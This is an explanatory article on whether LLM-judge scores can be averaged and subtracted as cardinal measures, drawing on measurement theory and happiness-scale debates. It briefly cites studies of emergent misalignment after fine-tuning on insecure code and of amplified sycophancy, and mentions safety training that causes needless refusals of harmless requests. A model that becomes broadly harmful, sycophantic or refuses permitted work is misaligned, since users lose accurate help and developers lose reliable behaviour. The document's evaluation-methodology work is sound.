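# Can LLM Judge Scores Be Treated as Cardinal Measures of Model Quality?

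## What does an LLM judge measure, and what is a score gap?

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to evaluate the answers of other language models. It reads a question and an answer and returns a number, or it reads two answers and names the better one. People used to do this job. Many of the qualities that developers want from a model, such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, have no answer key. A program cannot check, for example, whether medical advice was clear and suitably cautious. Papers on alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers and users intend) now routinely report average judge scores.

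Such a paper typically tests an intervention, a change meant to improve the model's behaviour. It may be fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), a new system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) or steering (a direct adjustment of the model's internal activations). The researchers average the judge's scores with and without the intervention, and the difference between the two averages is a score gap. The size of the gap can be read as the size of the improvement only if the scores are cardinal, meaning that a step from 4 to 5 stands for as much quality as a step from 8 to 9. How far judge scores support that reading depends first on what the judge returned and which two averages the researchers compared.

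### Why researchers use judges

The most obvious reason to use an LLM judge is scale. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) evaluated more than one million responses to study emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. A person who spent one minute on each response would need about eight years of full-time work. Cost also affects which judge researchers choose. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) graded more than 1,000 models with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of the larger and more expensive GPT-4o.

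LLM judges' scores would be of little use if they disagreed with people's judgments. The paper usually cited for their agreement is the 2023 one by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with human preferences between the answers. Roe and colleagues cite it to support the claim that judges are about as accurate as human evaluators on alignment-related scoring. Agreement here mostly means that judges and people prefer the same answer, which doesn't show that they agree on how much better it is.

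### What the judge reads and what it returns

A judge prompt contains the user's question, one or two answers, a list of criteria and instructions for formatting the reply. The wording strongly affects what a score means. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini score answers from 0 to 10, with instructions not to be overly harsh and to reward partially helpful answers. A template that accompanies PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, asks for a score above 5 whenever an answer meets its criteria. A 6 under the first prompt may not mean the same as a 6 under the second. A judge score records what one model outputs after reading one answer under one set of instructions. Separate evidence is needed to show that this output tracks helpfulness.

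Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades a single answer from 1 to some maximum. In pairwise scoring, it grades two answers in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking it only picks the better one. For the pairwise formats, Wang et al. run the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and average the results, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Researchers can report pairwise verdicts as a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer beats the other's, or convert them into scores with a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry.

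Pointwise scores come in two varieties, and the difference goes back to how a language model produces text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a number). The simplest procedure takes the most probable token and discards the rest. The alternative keeps the probabilities and computes a weighted average of all the scores that the judge might have given:

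score = Σ (i × pᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

where i runs over the permitted scores and pᵢ is the judge's probability for score i. Roe and colleagues use this method on a scale from 1 to 100, with the 20 most probable tokens. In their example the judge gives probability 0.4 to "75", 0.3 to "80" and 0.2 to "70". The products are 30, 24 and 14, which sum to 68. The probabilities sum to only 0.9, since the remaining tenth lies on tokens that the calculation leaves out, so the score is 68 / 0.9, or about 75.6. The simpler procedure would have returned 75.

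The weighted average can be a number that the judge would never have written. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the example of a judge that puts 60% probability on "30" and 40% on "40". The score is 34, although "34" itself had no probability. Calculating even a single score this way assumes that the scale is cardinal, because averaging treats the distance from 70 to 75 as equal to the distance from 75 to 80.

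### Preference datasets and two different gaps

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with a preferred (chosen) and a less preferred (rejected) answer. Human annotators usually supply the preferences, though some datasets take them from a model. Developers use this data to train models, for instance with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The same data can also test a judge. The first kind of score gap is the judge's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. It compares two fixed texts, not a model before and after a change. A positive gap means only that the judge scored the answers in the same order as the dataset's preference.

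Wang and colleagues ran this test on two such datasets, RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and MT-Bench. A judge earned one point for picking the annotators' choice, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong answer. GPT-4o scored 90.5% on RewardBench in its best set-up and 87.3% on MT-Bench. The agreement is impressive, but the MT-Bench score covers only pairs that people found easy, because Wang and colleagues kept just the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which the human raters were unanimous.

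In the same experiment, the weighted average beat the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. With GPT-4o as a pointwise judge that gave no reasoning before its score, the weighted average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Much of the benefit comes from ties. The most probable scores were equal on 17% of the pairs, and the weighted average was 72% accurate on those pairs. So the discarded probabilities hold information about which answer is better. They may also hold information about how much better it is, but accuracy cannot show this, because a judge that scores the chosen answer a tenth of a point higher gets the same credit as one that scores it five points higher.

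For an intervention, the relevant gap is the treated model's average score minus the untreated model's. Researchers may still take prompts from a preference dataset, but they no longer compare its chosen and rejected answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025), for example, used only the prompts from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. Unaligned models answered the prompts, five alignment models corrected the answers, and judges compared each original with its corrected version. The paper reports win rates from a majority vote of three models, which don't require measuring how many points a correction was worth.

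A paper may cite its judge's agreement with annotators on nine pairs in ten as validation, then report that an intervention added 0.8 points. That agreement supports the claim that the treated answers are better, but it doesn't show whether 0.8 points is a large improvement.

### A score gap reported as the effect of an alignment method

In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study SAIL, a method that trains a model on preferences between its own newly generated answers. They add a penalty that keeps the model close to a fixed reference model. They test this penalty on PKU-SafeRLHF and on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset for general instruction-following, with GPT-4 as the judge.

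For each test prompt, GPT-4 scores the trained model's answer and a reference answer on the UltraFeedback template's ten-point scale. The researchers subtract the reference's score from the model's and average the differences over prompts. They also report a win rate against the dataset's chosen answer and the share of ties.

| Dataset and model | Win rate, SAIL | Win rate, SAIL with penalty | Mean difference, SAIL | Mean difference, SAIL with penalty |
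|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen (0.5B) | 29% | 43% | −2.004 | −0.885 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen (0.5B) | 1% | 3% | −2.11 | −1.30 |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 (3.8B) | 15% | 30% | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| UltraFeedback, LLaMA-3 (8B) | 23% | 34% | −0.70 | −0.23 |

Every mean difference is negative, so the trained models still score below the reference answers on average. The effect of the penalty is the change between the two right-hand columns, for example 1.12 points for Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF. The reference score cancels out of that subtraction only if GPT-4 gives the reference the same score both times. In the PKU-SafeRLHF template, GPT-4 grades the two answers side by side, so the reference's score may depend on the answer it is paired with. The comparison also has no row for the models before preference training, so it can show what the penalty adds to SAIL but not how much alignment training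 improved the models overall.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the penalty significantly improves win rates on both datasets and for every model. The win rates bear this out. The mean differences agree in three rows and disagree in the fourth: for Phi-3 the win rate doubles while the mean difference gets worse. Ties fell from 60% to 40%, so losses rose from 25% to 30%. If wins and losses follow the scores, the model must have lost by wider margins or won by narrower ones. Whether the penalty helped Phi-3 then depends on whether those margins mean anything. (For their robot-control experiments the same researchers report Cohen's d, a difference divided by the spread of the results, but for the language models they give the raw points.)

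Other papers subtract one model's score from another's more directly, and their choice of comparison model determines what the gap can show. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) studies fine-tuning for models that run behind a safety filter. It subtracts the base model's helpfulness and harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model's and tests the per-prompt differences for significance. Schreiber and Goldstein considered comparison with the base model too blunt for their purpose, since even harmless fine-tuning can degrade a model. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then collected three completions from each copy for 240 prompts of their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They present the difference between the two copies' average scores as the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

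### Four claims that a gap may support

The weakest claim is about order: model A is better than model B. Such a claim can hold even when the judge changes. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chat models reinforce one-sided emotional attachment, replaced its judge with a second one and found that the two rankings of the tested models correlated at 0.98.

The sign of an effect is whether the intervention helped or did harm. Formally, a claim about the sign only orders two models, the treated and the untreated. In practice it is more demanding than a ranking, because the two models often differ only slightly and the claim attributes that difference to the intervention. In *CoMPASS*, the sign of the contrast between treatment and control changed with the judge in 7 of 24 cases, even though the ranking of models barely changed. Similarly, in *Don't Walk the Line*, the largest model still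 improved under a second judge, but the smaller models became less helpful.

A reader might next compare two effects as a ratio, concluding that one method works twice as well as another or that one model suffered three times the damage. Such ratios need an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in quality. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs, for example, the gap was 3.06 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.02 for Qwen3-235B. Their rule for diagnosing emergent misalignment needs no ratio, since it depends only on whether the gap is statistically significant. But they also correlate the gaps with model size (r = 0.67), and an ordinary correlation coefficient uses the size of every gap as given. The figures from Wu and colleagues show that two summaries of the same effects can imply different spacings. On UltraFeedback, the penalty had a larger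 effect for Qwen than for LLaMA-3 when measured by mean difference (0.81 points against 0.47), but a much larger effect for LLaMA-3 when measured by win rate (11 percentage points against 2).

The strongest claim gives the size of an effect in units that people care about, such as how many fewer users receive dangerous advice or how large an improvement a reader would notice. A judge's points have no such meaning by themselves. Roe and colleagues, who trained models repeatedly on their own outputs, count a trait as amplified when its score rises at least 15 points out of 100 above that of the first model in the series. They set the threshold to exceed the judge's run-to-run noise, so a 15-point rise is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show how much more sycophantic, for example, the model has become. They consider individual scores hard to interpret or to compare across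 traits, but say that consistent use of one metric still allows relative comparisons.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge's score gap with a human's in a small experiment on models that tidy up source code reconstructed from compiled programs. The judge and a human rater who did not know the hypotheses largely agreed on the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.77), and both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs. But the judge's gap was 2.8 times as large as the human's, a difference that checking only the ranking would have missed. One rater and 20 pairs are too few to estimate how much judges exaggerate in general, and the human may be the one who is wrong.

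## What must be true before differences between scores mean anything?

The standard account of when numerical differences carry information comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether sensations such as loudness could be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, traced the dispute to the word "measurement" and proposed classifying scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. By this test, an LLM judge's scores may be closer to a ranking than to thermometer readings.

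### The relabellings that each type of scale permits

A relabelling replaces every score x with a new score f(x). On an ordinal scale any f will do as long as it keeps the order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the labels 1, 2 and 3 hold no more information than 1, 7 and 40 would. On an interval scale one may choose only the unit and the zero point, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero is fixed and only the unit is free. (Stevens also lists a nominal scale, on which numbers are mere names, like those on football shirts.)

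| Scale | Permitted relabellings | Example | What they leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing f | mineral hardness | order |
| Interval | f(x) = ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius | order, and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | f(x) = ax, with a > 0 | length | order, ratios of differences, and ratios of values |

The middle row matters most for score gaps. Take any four scores w, x, y and z on an interval scale and relabel them all:

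(f(w) − f(x)) / (f(y) − f(z)) = a(w − x) / a(y − z) = (w − x) / (y − z)

The constant b disappears in the subtraction and a cancels in the division. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. The ratio between the temperatures themselves does change, since 20 is twice 10 in Celsius but the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

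On an interval scale, one gap can be twice another, but saying that a model became 20% better also requires a true zero. A rise from 4 to 4.8 is 20% on a scale from 1 to 10, but if the same ten grades are numbered from 0 to 9, it is a rise from 3 to 3.8, or 27%.

Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if its truth doesn't depend on which permitted scale one uses. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, apply this criterion to a published claim that cash recipients in poorer countries gained three times more happiness than those in richer ones. They object that the claim presumes a ratio scale. That seems too strict, because a gain is a difference, and ratios of differences need only an interval scale. But they also point out that nobody has shown that the many existing happiness measures are linear transformations of one another, and this objection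 counts against an interval scale too.

Narens (1981) notes that anyone who assumes a scale type also implicitly makes empirical assumptions about the variable. The claim that judge scores are cardinal therefore needs evidence.

### How a scale earns equal differences

For Stevens, an interval scale requires a procedure for determining whether two differences are equal. Thermometer makers did this by marking off equal expansions of a liquid. A researcher who writes "score the answer from 1 to 10" into a prompt has carried out no such procedure, so the equal spacing of the numerals doesn't show that they mark equal differences in quality.

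One way to supply the missing evidence is to compare differences directly. An evaluator sees two pairs of answers and decides which pair shows the larger improvement. *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, sets out when such comparisons are enough. They must form a consistent order, and they must add up. This means that if the evaluator finds the step from A to B at least as large as the step from P to Q, and the step from B to C at least as large as the step from Q to R, then the evaluator must also find the step from A to C at least as large as the step from P to R. There are also some technical conditions: there must be enough answers to match one difference against another, and no difference may be infinitely larger than another. If all these conditions hold, we can assign the answers numbers whose differences reproduce the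 evaluator's order, and the numbers are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero.

For this test, the judge has to be asked to compare differences in a separate question. Subtracting its pointwise scores won't work, because differences between numbers always add up, so the test would pass whatever scores the judge returned.

Another way to make differences meaningful is to use lotteries, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The evaluator chooses between a middling answer for certain and a gamble that yields an excellent answer with probability p and a poor one otherwise. Suppose the two options seem equally good when p is 0.7. If the poor answer counts as 0 and the excellent one as 1, the middling answer counts as 0.7, so the step from poor to middling is more than twice the step from middling to excellent. If the evaluator's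 choices are consistent in the ways the theory requires, the resulting utilities form an interval scale. But they also reflect the evaluator's attitude to risk. Someone who dreads a poor answer will accept the gamble only when p is high, and so will place the middling answer close to the top. A developer may want scores for medical advice to reflect that attitude, but it isn't quite what people mean by the quality of an answer.

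Choice probabilities can also provide a unit of measurement, because a statistical model can place two answers further apart the more reliably a judge prefers one to the other.

The last route is to take the unit from an external outcome. In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) argues that any spacing between values on a scale is valid if there is an external reason for each value. He was responding to researchers who held that only evenly spaced scales are legitimate and that the field of search engine evaluation should abandon or rescale most of its metrics. His example is a university with four ranks of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal, but the professors' average salary is still meaningful. Averaging the ranks as 1, 2, 3 and 4 would treat every promotion as equal, although the lowest promotion raises weekly pay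 by $50 and the highest by $150.

A developer could give judge grades a unit in the same way. Suppose the developer knew that 20% of users make a dangerous mistake after reading an answer graded 3, 2% after an answer graded 4, and almost none after an answer graded 5. The developer could then replace the grades with those rates, and moving an answer from 3 to 4 would count for about nine times as much as moving it from 4 to 5.

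In a 2016 draft, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, the economists Bond and Lang raise two difficulties with spacing grades by an outcome. First, the conclusion may depend on the outcome chosen, since grades spaced by dangerous mistakes needn't match grades spaced by user satisfaction. Second, if the outcome is available, it's unclear why anyone would not measure it directly. The second difficulty is weaker for judges than for happiness surveys, because a developer could record outcomes for a small sample of answers, use them to attach values to the grades, and then use the judge on a million other answers. The method still depends on whether the relation between grade and outcome holds for the new answers, and whether the reference outcome, most often human ratings, has a sound unit of its own.

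### How a relabelling can reverse an effect

Without evidence of this kind, a researcher cannot always trust even the sign of a gap between average scores. Suppose the untreated model scores 4 on every answer, while the treated model scores 5 on 60% of its answers and 3 on the other 40%. The treated model averages 4.2, so the intervention seems to have helped. If we relabel the top grade as 4.5 and leave the others alone, every answer keeps its rank, but the treated average becomes 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.9, and the intervention seems to have done harm. If the scale is only ordinal, both labellings are equally good, and the researcher cannot tell from the data which conclusion is right.

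The treated model has the higher median under the original labels, 5 against 4 for the untreated model, and it keeps the higher median under any other labels. Relabeling can reverse the order of the geometric means, although Pedersen and colleagues suggest that it can't. In this example, the treated model's geometric mean falls from 4.08 to 3.83, while the untreated model's stays at 4.

Economists call the condition that rules out such reversals first-order stochastic dominance. The treated model dominates the untreated one if, for every grade, the share of its answers at or above that grade is at least as large as the untreated model's, and for at least one grade it is larger.

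| Grade | Untreated answers at or above it | Treated answers at or above it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 60% | −40 points |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | +60 points |

The condition fails here, because the untreated model is ahead at grade 4 and the treated model at grade 5. To see why this matters, build each average from the bottom of the scale upwards. An answer that reaches grade 4 collects the step from 3 to 4, and one that reaches grade 5 collects the step from 4 to 5 as well. The gap is therefore

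gap = −0.4 × (step from 3 to 4) + 0.6 × (step from 4 to 5)

If every step is one point, the gap is 0.2. The gap falls to zero when the step from 3 to 4 is 1.5 times the step from 4 to 5, and it is negative at any larger ratio. The relabelling to 4.5 made the ratio 2, so the gap was negative. Some choice of steps can always produce a negative gap when the last column contains both positive and negative differences, but none can when every difference is zero or positive.

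Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, apply this arithmetic to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that long-run growth in income does not raise average happiness. In American survey data from 1973 to 2006, higher national income went with slightly fewer "not too happy" people but also with fewer "very happy" ones. The estimated effect on average happiness is negative, but it would become positive if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". The data may not support such a reversal, however. Even under the most extreme relabelling, which gives the top two categories the same value, the positive effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

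An intervention can plausibly make most answers better and some worse. For example, safety training may improve replies to dangerous requests but also cause needless refusals of harmless ones. Readers who see only two averages cannot tell whether this happened, but a table of how many answers received each grade would show it.

Dominance determines the sign of an effect but not its size. Suppose method A raises the share of answers at grade 4 or above by 20 percentage points and the share at grade 5 by 30, while method B raises both by 10, and nothing changes at the lower grades. Both methods raise the mean score under any labelling that keeps the grades in order. If the steps between grades are equal, A's gain is 2.5 times B's. The ratio approaches 2 if the step from 3 to 4 is much larger than the step from 4 to 5, and 3 if it is much smaller. Kaiser and Vendrik derive general bounds of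 this kind. In this example, they support the claim that A works at least twice as well as B, even though nobody knows the spacing between grades.

### What a judge score gap assumes

Using the gap between two models' average judge scores to measure how much better one model is requires five assumptions. The judge must score better answers higher than worse ones. Equal steps on the scale must represent equal steps in quality. A point must represent the same amount of quality on every prompt. The judge must score both models by the same rule. Finally, the scale must have enough room at both ends for a very good answer to score higher if it improves and a very bad one to score lower if it gets worse.

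Errors in order do the least damage if they are random, because they largely cancel over many answers. Uneven spacing doesn't cancel, so it can reverse a sign, as in the example above, or make equal effects look different. Pedersen and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which people study a list of words either thoroughly or briefly, then take a recall test after a short or a long delay. The longer delay weakens memory equally in both groups, but recall falls by 16 percentage points in the thorough group and by 30 in the brief group, because the curve from memory strength to recall is steeper in the middle than near the top. A researcher who compares the effect of one intervention on a strong model and a weak one faces the same problem, since the weak model may gain more points only because its answers fall where the judge's scale is more sensitive. Pedersen and colleagues stress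 that replication would not reveal the mistake, because the same curve would produce the same pattern each time.

Comparing happiness survey results also requires a single scoring rule. Economists call the rule people use to turn a feeling into an answer a reporting function, and comparisons of two groups normally assume that both use the same one. Bond and Lang (2019) report that tests consistently reject this assumption. With an LLM judge, a single model scores both sets of answers, which removes some sources of variation. The assumption can still fail if the intervention changes something other than quality that affects the judge's scores. If fine-tuning makes answers longer and the judge adds half a point for length, the gap between scores includes that half point.

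### A common unit across prompts

An average over prompts adds points that the judge awarded for very different things, such as a correct proof, a kind reply or a refusal to help with a burglary. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) describes the same problem with tests of knowledge, where one more mark represents the same gain in understanding everywhere only if all the questions are equally difficult for all students.

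Suppose, generously, that the judge spaces its grades evenly within each prompt. Its score for an answer to prompt i is then

score = aᵢ + bᵢ × quality

where aᵢ is how lenient the judge is on that prompt and bᵢ is how many points it gives for one unit of quality. If both models answer the same n prompts, the leniency drops out of the comparison:

average gap = (1/n) Σ bᵢ × dᵢ

where dᵢ is the treated answer's quality minus the untreated answer's on prompt i. If all the bᵢ are equal, the gap is proportional to the average improvement. Otherwise it is a weighted average, in which a prompt counts for more if the judge happens to spread its scores more widely there.

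The weights can change the conclusion. For example, a judge might give two points per unit of quality on code, but only half a point per unit on personal advice, where it keeps nearly all scores between 6 and 8. If half the prompts ask for code and half for advice, and an intervention improves the code by one unit but makes the advice worse by two, the scores rise by two points on code and fall by one on advice. The average score rises by 0.5 points, although average quality falls by half a unit.

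If the bᵢ are unknown, the sign of the average is reliable only when the intervention helps on at least one prompt and harms none, or harms at least one and helps none. The dominance check in the previous example makes a similar but less obvious assumption. It pools the answers to all prompts into one table of grades, which treats a 4 on one prompt as the same grade as a 4 on another.

A shared rubric helps to some extent because it gives grades a common description, such as 5 meaning "fully meets the user's need" for both code and advice. But the judge may apply that description more strictly to one than to the other. Preference datasets can't establish a common unit for scores across prompts, because their annotators only compare answers to the same prompt.

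Standardising the scores by dividing each prompt's scores by their spread equalises the units only if answers vary equally in quality on every prompt. On an easy factual question that every model gets right, most of the spread is noise, and standardising would magnify it.

Researchers could get better evidence by applying the methods already described for establishing cardinality across prompts. An evaluator could compare an improvement in code with an improvement in advice, or the researcher could relate both to one outcome, such as the time a user saves. Either way, somebody has to decide how much worse the advice can be in exchange for better code. That decision depends partly on values, and a researcher who averages the scores makes it unintentionally.

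Other precautions take less work. Researchers can report the gap separately for each type of prompt, since a gap with the same sign in every type is much harder to overturn. They can also use the same prompts for every model they compare, as Schreiber and Goldstein did. Ratios between gaps from papers with different prompts are more doubtful, because the mixture of prompts alone could account for them.

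### Is it wrong to average ordinal data?

Under a strict reading of Stevens's theory, we should not average judge scores until someone has shown that they form an interval scale. Stevens accepted that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averages "ought not to be used" with them, but he added that averaging often led to fruitful results and that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. He wrote that the averages are in error to the extent that the intervals are unequal.

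The best-known attack on the strict reading is a parable that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1953. A professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a machine, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages the first-years' numbers to test whether they could be a random draw from the machine. The professor protests that football numbers can't be added because they aren't even ordinal. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". An early response, *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, observed that Lord never stated the purpose of his story, and readers have disagreed about its moral ever since.

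The statistician was surely right about whether the machine had handed out unusually low numbers, but he learned nothing about the players. Similarly, a t-test on judge scores can show that the treated model's average score differs from the untreated model's by more than chance would explain. But it can't show that the difference in quality has the same size or, without dominance or some knowledge of the spacing, even the same sign. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) argues that the usual statistical procedures rarely assume anything about the level of measurement, and that what the numbers represent is a separate question.

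Some defend averaging on the grounds that it works in practice. Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, objects to reviewers who reject a t-test or a correlation merely because the data come from Likert scales, the familiar ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Defenders of this view cite real and simulated data in which such tests give the right answer even when the data badly violate the tests' assumptions. This evidence supports using significance tests on such data, but it doesn't show whether ratios between score gaps are meaningful.

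Some defenders distinguish a single rating from a scale that sums many. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that a single rating shouldn't be analysed as if its steps were equal, but disagree about sums and averages of several ratings. A pointwise judge score is a single rating of each answer. Practice in Syiem and Velloso's own field, human–computer interaction, is mixed. A sample of 94 papers from 2024 included 257 tests for differences among several groups or factors. Of these, 71 were versions of ordinary analysis of variance, which compares means, and 126 used one of two rank-based alternatives.

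Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three leading psychology journals and found that every article that mentioned Likert ratings and analysed ordinal data had treated the steps between ratings as equal. They show that this can produce effects where none exist, hide real effects, and make the group with the lower true average appear to have the higher one. Averaging several ratings does not solve the problem. In one of their examples, which compares the ratings of two films, an analysis that assumes equal steps and one that treats the ratings as ordered categories find strong differences in opposite directions. The ordered-category model fits the data much better.

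These demonstrations show that the errors can happen. Their frequency depends on the data and is harder to determine. The risk is greatest when the two groups differ in spread as well as in average, which is quite possible for a treated and an untreated model.

### The parallel dispute over happiness scores

Economists have fought over this question most thoroughly in research on happiness, where surveys ask people to rate their feelings and governments may act on the averages. Bond and Lang take the sceptical argument further than a relabelling of grades. They treat each reported category as a range, since people who call themselves "pretty happy" are not all equally happy. In their 2016 draft they compare two hypothetical groups:

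| | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Group B | 28% | 53% | 19% |

Group B has more people at the top and fewer at the bottom, so no relabelling of the three categories can reverse the order of the averages. But if happiness within each group follows a normal distribution and the boundaries between categories are set at 0 and 1, group B has both a higher mean (0.60 against 0.50) and a larger standard deviation (0.68 against 0.59). The two distributions therefore cross at the 13th percentile, below which B's members are less happy than those at the same percentile in A.

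Bond and Lang then replace each person's happiness x with −e^(−cx), which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the lower end of the scale. For any c above about 1.75, group A has the higher mean. They prove that a reversal of this kind is always possible when two such distributions differ in spread, and spreads estimated from real data almost never match exactly. In their 2019 paper, they report reversals under plausible transformations in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

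For judges, the argument means that a 7 covers a range of answers, and an intervention may improve or worsen answers within that range without changing the grade. Kaiser and Vendrik regard reversals of this second kind as highly speculative, because the data contain no direct information about changes within a category. They also argue that reversals generally require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that the evidence suggests people use it roughly linearly, though less so when there are only three options. In German panel data, they find reversals impossible or implausible for almost every variable they examine. Judges commonly choose from ten or a hundred grades, which leaves less room for change within each grade. But the evidence on linear use concerns people, and a language model may use numbers differently.

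*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) offers the most ambitious positive evidence. It uses about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether people's satisfaction ratings predict what they do a year later. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single rating predicted moving house, leaving a partner, changing job or going into hospital better than a set of economic and social variables did. The relation was also nearly linear, with each further point of satisfaction lowering the probability of leaving by a similar amount. It wasn't strictly linear, but allowing for curves improved the predictions only a little. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people somehow use a reliable numerical scale for their feelings.

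Pedersen and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted, because prediction isn't measurement. The number of Beach Boys records a person has bought would predict heart disease, since it correlates with age, but it isn't a measure of health. Bond and Lang make a related point about test scores, which correlate with wages even though they are ordinal.

The straight line is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, but it tests two assumptions at once. If people space their ratings evenly and leave in proportion to their dissatisfaction, the probability of leaving a job will be linear in the rating. It will also be linear if the ratings are uneven and the tendency to leave is uneven in a way that compensates. It would be odd for the two to cancel out across four areas of life in three countries, so the finding makes approximately even spacing more likely, though it doesn't prove it. Judges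 could be tested in a similar way, by plotting their grades against something that users later do.

*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close to cardinal a measure is, rather than just whether it is ordinal or cardinal. Stevens similarly remarked that averages are wrong to the extent that intervals are unequal. For any particular score gap, a researcher who has the full distribution of grades can calculate how uneven the scale would have to be to overturn the result. In the worked example, the intervention helped unless the step from 3 to 4 is more than 1.5 times the step from 4 to 5. The researcher can then compare that figure with what is known about how the judge uses its scale.

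## Do judges use the numbers on a scale evenly?

Researchers can test whether a judge spaces its scores evenly by changing only the scale, for example from 0–5 to 0–100. If the spacing is even on both scales, the two sets of scores will differ only by a uniform shift or stretch, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do. Any other difference means the spacing is uneven on at least one scale. A match after conversion wouldn't prove that the spacing is even, because the judge could space its scores unevenly in the same way on both scales.

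### Changing the range

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this test on thirteen ranges. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded its own answers to six benchmarks on every range, while the answers, the criteria and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Kim and colleagues then converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages for some of the ranges on four benchmarks: MATH-500 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), Arena-Hard (difficult open-ended requests) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

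| Range | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 83.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| 0 to 50 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 82.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 84.1 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 79.4 | 88.3 | 77.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 89.9 | 77.6 |

Most ordinary ranges moved the averages much less than the unusual ones did. On 0–10, 0–50 and 0–100, the averages on all six benchmarks stayed within 4.1 points of their values on 0–5, and outside Arena-Hard the largest difference was 2.2. On 0.74–1.48, the Arena-Hard average fell by 7.5 points. Evaluators don't use ranges like 0.74–1.48 in practice, so the larger shifts matter mainly as a clue to how the judge arrives at a number. But a shift of 4.1 points out of 100 equals 0.41 on a ten-point scale, close to the 0.47-point difference between LLaMA-3 with and without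 the SAIL penalty on UltraFeedback.

The shift wasn't uniform, so it may not cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. Moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale lowered the Arena-Hard average by 4.1 points and raised the MATH-500 average by 1.3. The Arena-Hard drop may come from answers that the judge rates near the top, which get 5 out of 5 on the coarse scale but perhaps 93 out of 100 on the fine one.

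Individual scores moved more than the averages. Across the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of individual scores differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Ten points is a sensible threshold because rounding could account for differences up to that size if the judge used only whole numbers on the 0–5 scale. Some of the larger differences are probably noise. In a separate experiment on other benchmarks, GPT-5-mini repeated its own grade on a five-point scale only 73% to 83% of the time when given the same prompt. The averages are better evidence because random changes largely cancel over hundreds of answers.

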